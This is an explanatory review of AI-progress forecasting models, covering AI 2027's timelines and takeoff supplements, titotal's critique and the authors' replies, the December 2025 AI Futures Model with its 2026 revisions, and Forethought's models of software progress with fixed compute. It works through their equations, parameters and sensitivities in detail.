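AI 2027 is a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. AI Futures Project published it in April 2025 with two quantitative supplements on software progress. The timelines forecast estimates when a company will have a superhuman coder, and the takeoff forecast estimates how long it then takes to reach superintelligence. AI labour drives most of the acceleration in these forecasts, whereas GATE's equation for software research leaves it out.

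A superhuman coder can do any coding task in AI research as well as the company's best engineer and 30 times faster. The company needs no more than 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many copies as it has engineers.

### From time horizons to a superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, use two methods. The simpler one extrapolates the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. They take METR's measurements at an 80% success rate, and each chooses the horizon that a superhuman coder would need:

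| Median input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon at the start | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Horizon required | 10 years | 1.5 months |
| Current doubling time | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Chance that growth is exponential | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that growth is faster than exponential | 45% | 40% |
| Time to make the AI 30 times faster and cheaper | 4 months | 4 months |
| AI R&D uplift from a superhuman coder | 8.5 | 5.5 |

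Lifland thinks six months would be enough on real work. He raises the figure to ten years for METR's tasks because they have clearer feedback than real projects, and because the people who set the human times were often new to the code.

Going from 15 minutes to ten working years takes a little over 16 doublings. If growth is exponential, that is 73 months. In the faster case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so n doublings take

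4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months

and Lifland's requirement is only 37 months away. The sum can never exceed 45 months, however many doublings remain. Jurkovic's requirement is about 80 times lower than Lifland's, but in the faster case this saves only eight months.

### How uplift shortens the wait

These figures are months of progress at the 2024 pace. Lifland and Jurkovic assume that software supplied half of AI progress in 2024 and compute the other half. AI assistance speeds up only the software half, so the overall pace relative to 2024 is

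v = ½ × u + ½

where u is the AI R&D uplift, or how many times faster software research goes with AI assistance than without it. An uplift of 8.5 therefore makes overall progress 4.75 times faster. The uplift starts at about 1.1 and grows exponentially with the share of the distance already covered:

u = 1.1 × (8.5 ÷ 1.1)^x

Here x runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the superhuman coder. Lifland adds the four months for speed and cost and gets 77 months in the exponential case and 41 in the faster one. Uplift shortens these to about 40 and 21 months, which, counting from spring 2025, gives summer 2028 and the beginning of 2027. With median parameters, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives September 2028 and January 2027. Without uplift, the exponential case would reach the superhuman coder in late 2031.

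Lifland and Jurkovic prefer their other method, benchmarks and gaps. It starts when AI matches the best human experts on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, and then adds the time needed to overcome the further difficulties of real work. At the 2024 pace of progress, Lifland allows 18 months for longer tasks, 6.9 for cost and speed, 6 for working without ready-made tests, and 11.6 for everything else. The same kind of uplift then shortens the total. The forecast also halves the growth of compute from 2029 and slows human research from about 2028 if no superhuman coder has arrived. A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* considers such continued growth implausible, but it mainly affects the later dates.

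Both methods draw their inputs at random over many simulations. Three professional forecasters from a company called FutureSearch also gave estimates. The median years were:

| Forecast of April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | 2027 | 2027 | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall view, including factors outside the models | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

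So neither author's overall median was 2027. They considered it one of the most likely single years, with a long tail of later dates.

### An uplift that never fades

The equation for v has no difficulty exponent, so if AI permanently doubled the pace of software research, software efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* acknowledges that the forecasters had not noticed this assumption.

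This example again assumes that research effort doubles and software efficiency triples every year, with a permanent twofold uplift from AI. In the last column, the uplift doubles research effort in the semi-endogenous model, with β = 0.63 and λ = 1.

| Years | No uplift | Twofold uplift, gains never harder | Twofold uplift, diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 9 | 81 | 22 |
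| 3 | 27 | 729 | 73 |
| 4 | 81 | 6,561 | 231 |
| 5 | 243 | 59,049 | 711 |

After five years, the two versions of the same uplift differ by a factor of 83, because diminishing returns in one version bring growth back down to 3.8x in the second year and 3.1x in the fifth.

The mistake is easy to make because the trend the forecasters extrapolated already included growing research effort. If AI compresses ten years of that trend into five, the company also has five fewer years to hire people and buy chips. An uplift measured at one moment doesn't account for this lost time. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines uplift as the number of weeks of unaided research that equal one week with AI, and deliberately leaves out the effect of easy improvements running out.

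The effect on the forecast was smaller than the table suggests, because software was only half of progress and the wait was usually shorter than five years. In May 2025, Lifland changed the model so that each doubling of total research effort produces the same amount of progress, as in Davidson's model. This moved the median by 13 months for time horizons and 8 months for benchmarks and gaps. With his other changes, the median went from August 2027 to February 2029 for time horizons and from December 2028 to March 2030 for benchmarks and gaps.

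### From a superhuman coder to superintelligence

The takeoff forecast does include diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume a superhuman coder in March 2027 and no further growth in training compute. For each later milestone, they ask how long a fixed number of human researchers would take to reach it on the same hardware without AI help. They then divide that time by an uplift that rises from one milestone to the next:

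| Milestone | Uplift | Human-only years to the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

The superhuman AI researcher matches the best human researcher but is faster and more numerous. The superintelligent AI researcher's lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the company's median researcher, with both leads measured in doublings. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead in every cognitive task.

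The 19 years of human-only work would take nine months at a constant uplift of 25, but it takes less than four months because the uplift grows to 250 along the way.

A superhuman coder writes code about 100 times faster than today's teams, but Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that it would speed up algorithmic progress only fivefold. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and decide what to test next. The speedup would come from changes such as concentrating chips on the most urgent project, running smaller experiments and catching bugs early.

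For the superhuman AI researcher, the AI 2027 takeoff forecast starts by assuming that every employee works 30 times faster with the same chips. Each employee then has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thought. Using small informal polls, the forecast estimates that this reduces the pace to 22% of what it would otherwise be, leaving a speedup of about 7. It multiplies that by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best, then subtracts something because copies of one AI share blind spots, which gives 26. Multiplying separate speedups, the method used for the superhuman coder, gave 417, which the forecast rejects as too high. This also casts some doubt on the speedup of 5 estimated for the superhuman coder, although the effects multiplied there were more modest.

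The uplift of 250 is based on a survey of eight current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind about research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from the results. Their median answer was that progress would be 3.25 times faster if everyone had the taste of the company's best researcher instead of its median one. Two improvements of this size multiply the uplift by about ten.

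### The returns to research

The human-only times come from an assumption about cumulative research. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that humanity will have done the equivalent of 10 years of research, at the 2025 pace, when AI matches the company's median researcher. They guess that people alone would need 5 more years to get from there to a superhuman AI researcher. The next milestone is twice as far, so it takes twice as many doublings of the total:

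15 × (15 ÷ 10)² − 15 = 19 years

AI 2027 derives r from the same guess. Going from 10 to 15 years of research is 0.6 doublings, and its survey suggested that this step raised uplift fivefold, or 2.3 doublings. Dividing 2.3 by 0.6 gives an r of about 4. If the step takes 10 years instead of 5, r falls to 2.3 and the following stage takes 60 human-only years instead of 19. At the same uplifts, that stage would last 11 months instead of less than four. The guess has an 80% interval of 1 to 25 years, so the calculation hardly constrains r.

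*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calls this estimate crude and says that each doubling of uplift took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the simple model, the ratio of successive doubling times is 2^(1/r − 1), which is 0.6 when r is 4. The difference comes from the later stages. Between the superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence, cumulative research grows from 15 to 129 human-only years, or 3.1 doublings, while the uplift rises 80-fold, or 6.3 doublings. That implies an r of about 2 and a ratio of 0.7.

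Kokotajlo and Lifland defend high returns by distinguishing two ways to measure software progress. Researchers usually measure down, estimating how much less compute 2025 algorithms need to match the AI of 2015. They could also measure up, estimating how much more compute 2015 algorithms would need to match the AI of 2025. The second number could be far larger, or infinite if the old algorithms could never reach the new capability. Davidson doubles his estimate of r to allow for this, but Kokotajlo and Lifland consider that adjustment too small. Their argument is plausible for new kinds of capability, but hard to test because nobody can run the old algorithms at the necessary scale.

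AI 2027 sets no explicit ceiling on software efficiency and treats GATE's default of 10,000 as far too low. In the scenario, uplift eventually reaches 1,000,000. AI 2027 makes little attempt to estimate the limit, because the story would be much the same if uplift levelled off at 1,000.

### titotal's critique and the replies

The timelines forecast soon drew detailed criticism from a pseudonymous computational physicist, titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. One target was the faster-than-exponential curve, for which Lifland and Jurkovic had published no equation. With their median values it is

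H = 15 minutes × (1 − t ÷ 45)^(−6.6)

where H is the horizon and t is the number of months of progress at the 2024 pace. H becomes infinite at 45 months whatever the starting horizon, so an AI that began at a nanosecond would still become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. The 10% reduction per doubling had no stated derivation, and the original simulations never varied it. titotal fitted another accelerating curve to METR's data equally well, and it gave a horizon of a few months in 2030.

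Lifland replied in a comment that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but he found titotal's alternative less plausible. He thinks that going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks, because it requires fewer new skills. This is a reason to expect acceleration at long horizons, but about two fifths of the time the curve saves comes before the horizon reaches a month and a half, where the argument is weaker. Lifland's May update partly addressed this by varying the reduction and making acceleration more likely to begin at longer horizons, though titotal saw no good reason for a delayed start either.

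The authors withdrew one argument for acceleration. They had claimed that shorter delays between training a model and releasing it made the true trend steeper than the measured one. titotal pointed out that shorter delays make recent progress look faster than it was.

titotal tested the uplift formula by running it backwards. Projected back to 2022, it implies that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than three years earlier. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. Lifland answered that he had not examined this part of the critique closely, but that the overall effect of uplift seemed intuitively reasonable.

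In December 2025, the authors disclosed a bug in the same formula. They had meant to interpolate the part of the uplift above 1:

u = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 ÷ 0.1)^x

Halfway to a superhuman coder, the intended formula gives an uplift of 1.87, but the published code gave 3.06. The forecasters estimate that this bug made their median forecast about nine months too early. The intended formula also avoids titotal's result, because its uplift approaches 1 going back in time and never falls below it.

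For benchmarks and gaps, the supplement presents a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, but the simulation never uses it. Instead, each forecaster directly enters a date range for reaching the required score. Lifland defended adjusting such estimates by judgement, but agreed that the text should have made this clearer and said the method might be better without RE-Bench. He also conceded that a graph the team had shared publicly did not represent the model's typical path. The team paid titotal $500 for finding the errors.

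titotal and the forecasters disagree most about whether anyone should use such a model at all. titotal wants strong theory or a good fit to past data before people base decisions on a forecast, and notes that the simplest version had about nine parameters for 11 data points. In a longer reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters argue that the alternative is intuition alone, and that combining intuition with a model is better. This is a fair defence of building the model but gives little reason to trust a particular date. Lifland at first said the critique would not move his median significantly, then edited his comment to say that it plausibly would. The replacement model that AI Futures Project released that December put full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because it gives AI assistance less effect before that point.

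## The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced both AI 2027 supplements with one model that covers progress from today's AI-assisted research to superintelligence. The new model includes the diminishing returns that the timelines forecast had left out, and it treats both experiment compute and labour as inputs to research. Research taste also has a much larger role than in AI 2027, which had used it mainly to estimate a single uplift figure. Taste now rises with effective compute, and it largely determines whether progress accelerates once AI does all the research.

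The model has three stages. The first ends with an automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff while using no more than 5% of its compute. This is a weaker milestone than the superhuman coder of AI 2027, which also had to be 30 times faster than the best engineer. The second stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, whose research taste matches that of the best human researcher, so the company no longer needs human researchers. In the third stage, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. On the way it passes two general milestones, first Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then artificial superintelligence. The same equations apply throughout, but coding matters most in the first stage and research taste in the other two.

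### From coding labour to experiments

A reader who had talked to the developers summarised the equations in a comment under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. The chain starts with the labour available for each coding task i:

Gᵢ = Hᵢ + ηᵢ × Aᵢ

Hᵢ is human labour, Aᵢ is the compute that runs AI coders on the task, and ηᵢ is the labour each unit of this compute supplies. ηᵢ is zero until effective compute reaches the level the task requires, then keeps rising as AI gets better at the task. The share of tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute.

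The model then combines the tasks into total coding labour, L, using a CES function with an exponent of −2. This exponent implies an elasticity of substitution of only a third, so the tasks that AI can't do limit how much automating the others raises L. Next, the model applies a parallel penalty by raising L to the power λ, which is about 0.5.

Coding labour and experiment compute, K, together produce experiment throughput, X:

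X = [α × (K^0.65)^(−0.155) + (1 − α) × (L^0.5)^(−0.155)]^(−1/0.155)

With an exponent of 0.65, a tenfold increase in experiment compute counts as about a 4.5-fold increase. The value of −0.155 makes labour and compute slight complements, so there is a limit to how much coding labour alone can speed up research. The model's 90% interval for this limit runs from 2 to 201. Its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 20, which implies an α of 0.63.

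The figures below use these values to follow the effects of automation through the chain. They assume that AI supplies unlimited labour for the tasks it can do, that people divide their labour evenly among the rest, and that experiment compute stays constant. All quantities start at 1.

| Share of coding tasks automated | Coding labour | After the parallel penalty | Experiment throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
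| 50% | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 32 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 32 | 2.9 |

A thousandfold rise in coding labour thus produces less than a threefold rise in experiments. If unlimited labour could speed up research by a factor of 2 or 201 instead of 20, the rise in experiments would be 1.3-fold or 5.5-fold. Compute has a larger effect than labour. With the original values, ten times the experiment compute raises experiment throughput 2.5-fold, while ten times the coding labour raises it 1.5-fold.

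The company in the model gives fixed shares of its compute to training, experiments and AI coders. A reader asked why it doesn't choose the best split, and one of the developers replied that it isn't clear what "best" means. A company that wanted the most effective compute at the end of the year would use all its compute for experiments at first and then all of it for training, which no real company does.

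### Research taste

Experiments are only as useful as the choice of what to test. The model therefore multiplies throughput by taste:

R = T × X

A median human researcher has a taste of 1. One at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7 in the version of December 2025, meaning that this researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from the same experiments. Taste follows a lognormal distribution, so each standard deviation above the median multiplies it by about 1.5. AI moves up this scale by a constant number of standard deviations for each order of magnitude of effective compute, which makes its taste a power of effective compute:

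T ∝ E^m

In the model, AI replaces researchers once its research taste exceeds theirs, and the company's taste is the average across the humans and AIs who then do the work. An AI with the median researcher's taste raises this average by only about 12%, because it replaces just the weaker half of the staff. An AI at the 99.9th percentile raises it about 3.4-fold. In Kokotajlo's version of the model, AI reaches median taste in May 2030, when AI coders have sped up coding about tenfold.

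Research effort then enters Jones's law as before:

dS/dt = R × S^(1−β)

In the median case β is 0.315, so each doubling of software efficiency makes further progress 24% harder. Research effort would have to grow by about 41% a year to keep efficiency tripling annually. The growth rate of software efficiency in 2024 is a separate input that sets how much progress a given amount of research effort produces. Multiplying software efficiency by training compute gives effective compute, which determines both the tasks AI can do and its taste, and these in turn affect research effort.

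Taste can't grow exponentially for ever, so the model gives it an upper limit and slows its growth as it approaches that limit. Lifland considers the exponential a good approximation around the human range. The law for S above has no upper limit. If compute is fixed, research effort barely grows once taste has levelled off, and each doubling of efficiency takes up to 24% longer than the last. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the limits slow the path to superintelligence somewhat but usually don't affect it much.

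The evidence for the taste equation is thin. In a survey of 12 people, an extra standard deviation of taste was worth about as much near the top of the profession as in the middle, which supports the lognormal form within the human range but not beyond it. The equation implies that an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would be about 50 times as good at choosing experiments. The reader who summarised the model had no idea whether that was right, and suspected that averaging undervalues the best people, since a few of them set the direction for everyone else. Lifland answered that the team had meant to change the averaging but ran out of time, and that a more faithful version would have to track the experiment budget of each human and AI.

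Another commenter's deeper objection is that taste comes from experience with experiments and goes out of date as research moves into new territory. If so, a shortage of chips slows the growth of taste as well as the experiments, but in the model taste depends only on how capable the AI is.

### When taste alone sustains acceleration

Suppose AI does all the research, compute is fixed and coding improves no further. Software efficiency is then the only thing that raises effective compute, so T grows as S^m. The growth rate of efficiency is

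g_S ∝ S^(m−β)

Progress accelerates if m is larger than β, which the developers call a taste-only singularity. In the median case, m is 0.248, so a tenfold gain in efficiency makes taste about 1.8 times better. The same gain makes further progress about 2.1 times harder, so growth slows.

The developers express the result as the ratio between successive doubling times of AI R&D uplift:

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

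With 0.315 and 0.248 this is 1.2, so each doubling of uplift takes 20% longer than the one before. Uplift here grows in proportion to taste, which doubles once for about every four doublings of software efficiency, so each doubling of efficiency takes only 5% longer than the last. The median case is therefore close to the threshold, and m would need to be about a quarter larger to cross it.

With Lifland's parameters, 38% of simulations meet the condition. In 17%, b is below 0.7, so they are at least as explosive as AI 2027's median case. The developers attribute most of the difference from AI 2027 to slower growth in taste. They now estimate this growth from how quickly AI has moved through the human range on various past measures. Their assumption about how fast ideas become harder to find is still fairly optimistic.

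A simulation that fails the condition can still reach superintelligence soon. In most cases the company keeps adding chips, which make its models more capable and allow more experiments, and automated coding helps a little. The median simulation takes about five years to go from an automated coder to superintelligence. Lifland puts the probability of this taking less than three years at 60%, compared with the model's 43%, partly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production. He also expects a company with almost unlimited labour to move into kinds of research that need fewer chips. This second reason is an objection to the CES function itself, which keeps the weights on labour and compute fixed however plentiful labour becomes.

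### From time horizons to a compute requirement

The model needs an estimate of how much effective compute an automated coder requires. Cotra and Davidson started from estimates of the human brain's computation. The December version instead extrapolates METR's time horizons, and uses them only for this estimate.

The developers first estimate how effective compute grew over the years for which METR has measurements, so that they can express the horizon trend in terms of effective compute instead of time. Suppose the horizon doubled every 5.5 months, the median in the December version, while effective compute grew by 1 OOM a year. Each doubling then took about 0.46 OOM. If effective compute later grew by only half an OOM a year, the next doubling would take 11 months, or longer if doublings also became harder. A slowdown in chips or hiring therefore delays the automated coder, and AI assistance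 brings it forward.

Each forecaster then chooses the time horizon that an automated coder would need at an 80% success rate. Kokotajlo chose three years of human work, and Lifland chose about 125 years. Lifland's figure is 5.4 doublings higher, which would take two and a half years if each doubling took 5.5 months. In the model, AI can do every coding task once compute reaches the resulting requirement. The developers set the rest of the curve partly by matching it to their estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today.

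Lifland and Kokotajlo both expect horizon doublings to get easier. They argue that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must become infinite. A separate parameter sets how much easier each doubling gets, and it strongly affects the forecast. If 20 doublings remain and each needs 10% less effective compute than the last, the total is 8.8 times what the first one needs. If each needs 1% less, the total is 18 times. With the 1% setting, one of the developers got a date of January 2040 for an automated coder. Across the range that METR considered, the date moves from 2028 to 2049. METR suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the parameter's value, and thinks that rough estimates of uplift would narrow the date much more.

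Kokotajlo tried the exponential case with his own parameters. This delayed his forecast for the automated coder by five years, to 2034, but using a doubling time of four months, closer to the recent trend, brought it forward to 2030. He was reluctant to treat the recent speed as a sign that doublings were getting easier, because other benchmarks had also sped up and companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. That expansion has to slow once reinforcement learning uses most of their training compute.

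### What moved the date by five years

With median parameters, the AI 2027 timelines forecast gives a superhuman coder in January 2027 if horizon growth is faster than exponential. The new model gives December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the difference as follows:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less effect from AI assistance before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
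| New parameter values, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the company's compute and workforce | 1 year |
| Experiment compute included as an input | 1 year |

The two years in the first row come from the diminishing returns that AI 2027 had left out and from the new model's much lower uplift halfway to a superhuman coder. The bug in the old interpolation formula accounts for about half of the difference in uplift, and AI 2027's more optimistic choice of curve accounts for the rest.

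About three of the five years, those in the first and last rows, come from how research turns into software progress. New data contributed less. Horizons at the 80% success rate had grown more slowly than the developers expected, which added 0.6 years, but that figure leaves out a strong result from Claude Opus 4.5 at the 50% rate. The developers say that better modelling changed their views more than new evidence did. The delay is therefore easy to reverse, because direct evidence that AI already speeds up research a great deal would count against its largest component.

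The model also predicts a slower takeoff than before, though it still gives a 38% chance of one as fast as AI 2027's median. The share of simulations that meet the taste condition is also 38%, but this is a coincidence. Very slow takeoffs became less likely because compute now keeps growing in the model.

### Sensitivity

The date of the automated coder depends most on three inputs: the current doubling time of the horizon, the horizon required, and how much easier each doubling gets. All three concern the compute requirement rather than software research.

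The length of takeoff depends most on how fast AI's research taste improves with effective compute. Other inputs can also make the time from an automated coder to superintelligence longer than six and a half years. They include the growth rate of software efficiency in 2024, the advantage of the best researchers over the median one, the slowdown from having ten times less experiment compute, and AI's research taste when coding is fully automated.

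The horizon settings also seem to affect takeoff, but mainly through its starting date. The reader who summarised the equations had noticed that takeoff took 2.7 years when each horizon doubling was 10% easier and more than four years when growth was exponential. A developer tested this by reaching nearly the same starting date in two ways:

| Setting changed | Automated coder | Superintelligence |
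|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 1% easier | January 2040 | March 2044 |
| Current doubling time of 9.5 months | December 2039 | February 2044 |

Takeoff lasts four years and two months in both cases. The developer says this is because the company's compute grows more slowly in later years, so a takeoff that begins later gets less help from new chips.

This is one reason early dates tend to come with fast takeoffs in the model. Of the simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a lower b than AI 2027's median case, about twice the share among all simulations. Kokotajlo isn't sure that early dates and fast takeoffs are really correlated. He reasons that if automation comes late, companies will have far more chips by then, and the first system to cross the threshold may use them so inefficiently that improvements come quickly.

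### Revisions in 2026

Lifland and Kokotajlo adjust the model's output to make their own forecasts. In December both moved their medians for the automated coder later by a year or more. Lifland did so because of unknown errors and possible shortages of training data. The model represents data only by assuming that it improves in step with algorithms.

By April both medians had moved the other way, Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Both forecasters shortened the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5, because of METR's revised task suite and results for newer models. Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. These changes affected the compute requirement and left the software equations as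 they were.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways to set the requirement, coding uplift and revenue, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They now give the most weight to uplift. METR had recommended this method in February, and Kokotajlo had wanted to use it from the start but lacked the data. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1, the speed that AI adds, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's medians are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The added speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

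The weak point is the value used for today's speedup. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound. That figure comes from a METR study that found speedups of 1.04 to 1.2, which are probably too low because developers who valued AI were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees surveyed in April estimated a speedup of about 4. Starting from 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030, and starting from 4 moves it to September 2027. This range of under three years is far narrower than the two decades that the horizon parameter can produce.

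Using revenue takes more guesswork, because nobody knows how much an automated coder would bring in. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure of AI performance. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, but he had chosen the parameters for each himself, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

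Two of the August changes directly concern software progress, and both slow the forecast. In earlier versions of the model, a better algorithm improved the company's AI immediately. The model now simulates the training run needed before the improvement takes effect, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Ord's objection to explosive growth equations is based on this delay.

The second change corrects the conversion from horizons to effective compute. The developers had assumed that software was improving only as fast as people alone could improve it. If AI is already helping, effective compute has been growing faster than that, so each horizon doubling has required more effective compute than they assumed. Suppose people alone would produce 1 OOM of effective compute a year and the actual figure, with AI's help, is 1.2. If the horizon doubles every four months, 15 more doublings take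 five years and require 6 OOMs. The old version would have required only 5 OOMs and, at the faster rate, predicted the 15th doubling ten months too early.

Lifland's new estimates of taste have the opposite effect. Early results from P-Zero Research, which is developing a test of research taste, led him to raise his estimates of both how fast AI gains taste and how large an advantage the best researchers have. The following table shows the value of b that the formula gives for each forecaster's values. The comparison is rough because it uses Lifland's December β and his conversion from speed to m for everyone.

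| Forecaster | Speed of taste growth | Best researchers' taste (median = 1) | Approximate m | Each uplift doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.25 | 20% longer |
| Lifland, August | 2.3 | 4 | 0.29 | 7% longer |
| Halstead, August | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.36 | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo, August | 3 | 4 | 0.38 | 11% shorter |

By this calculation, the three forecasters fall on different sides of the threshold, although their inputs differ by less than a third. Halstead adds that Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on taste in the preliminary results. The test covers only tasks with checkable outcomes, and P-Zero Research had not published it.

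The August changes made timelines slightly shorter overall. The developers also stated for the first time that their dates assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government action or agreement to slow it down.

Three months later the forecasts moved much more. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not be surprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would be five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, the earliest of their forecasts was Kokotajlo's, which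 gave a 50% chance of arrival before 2029.

This revision depends more directly on a software assumption than the other 2026 revisions do. In December, the largest single reason for later dates was the expectation that AI assistance would have little effect before coding was fully automated, but METR's estimate suggests that the effect is already large. That estimate is imprecise. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, which is itself a guess, METR's outer values imply that AI has made progress 1.2 to 2.4 times faster. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn of possible modelling errors, though they doubt that any would undermine the main conclusion.

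The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks much of the revision was overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace and METR's report mostly confirmed it.

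## Forethought's models of software progress with fixed compute

In most simulations of the AI Futures Model, a company keeps adding chips during takeoff. Two Forethought papers from 2025 examine whether software progress could still accelerate without new chips once AI does all the research. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Eth and Davidson, uses past data to address this question. A later paper, by Davidson and Houlden, simulates how fast and how far software would progress. Both start when a company deploys AI that can do every task in AI research, which they call ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation).

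### Software gains compared with research effort

Eth and Davidson compare the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. In estimating efficiency growth, they give the most weight to language models. They start from Ho and colleagues' 8-month halving time for training compute and a 3.6-month halving time for the cost of running a model. The training figure leaves out improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, while the cost figure includes the effects of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They settle on a halving time of about six months for both training and running models.

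To estimate r, the returns to software R&D, they rely on Epoch AI's analyses of five fields:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Eth and Davidson consider the vision estimate the most relevant of these to frontier AI, but its 90% interval runs from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate also measures research effort by the number of researchers, which misses any change in their average quality. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models that also range from below 1 to above 1.

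Even with r below 1, progress could be fast for a while. Suppose r is 0.7 and the first doubling of software takes a month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but the first five happen within ten months and improve software about 30-fold. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly comparable to a year of recent AI progress from software and hardware together.

A fixed stock of chips would limit how many experiments AI researchers could run, and each new generation of AI might take months to train. Eth and Davidson respond that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the past, so a company could keep speeding up both on the same hardware. They conclude that accelerating progress is at least fairly likely, though they aren't confident either way.

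### The simulation

Davidson and Houlden use Jones's law with a Cobb-Douglas mix of AI labour and experiment compute. They measure software by its value to research, so a doubling is any improvement that helps as much as running twice as many copies of the AI. By this measure, they estimate that software has recently doubled every three months. That is twice as fast as their estimate for training efficiency, because more efficient training also produces more capable AI.

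Without a ceiling, each doubling time would be the previous one multiplied by

2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here p is the parallel penalty λ multiplied by α, the weight on labour. It is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when AI labour doubles. Forethought's r, which equals λα/β, already accounts for experiment compute being fixed.

For the same r, the later paper makes both acceleration and slowdown much gentler than Eth and Davidson's examples, which in effect set p to 1. With the later paper's median p of 0.3, each doubling takes 3% less time than the last if r is 1.2, 14% less if r is 3.6, and 37% more if r is 0.4. With p at 1, the figures would be 11% less, 39% less and 183% more.

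Each simulation draws four inputs independently:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software R&D (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling (OOMs) | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

As software approaches the ceiling, r falls steadily to zero. Davidson and Houlden set λ at 0.6, though they know of no good evidence for its value, and they assume that labour and compute have equal weight.

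### The initial speed-up

For the simulation, Davidson and Houlden assume that a company replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times faster. This gives it 900 times as much research labour. They compare several estimates of how much faster software would then improve:

| Method | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Survey of five researchers, asked for the total | 10 |
| Same survey, asked about separate sources of gain | 28 |
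| AI 2027's poll about working with less compute | 21 |
| AI 2027's list of specific gains | 5 for a superhuman coder, 417 for a superhuman AI researcher |
| Cobb-Douglas equation | 15 |

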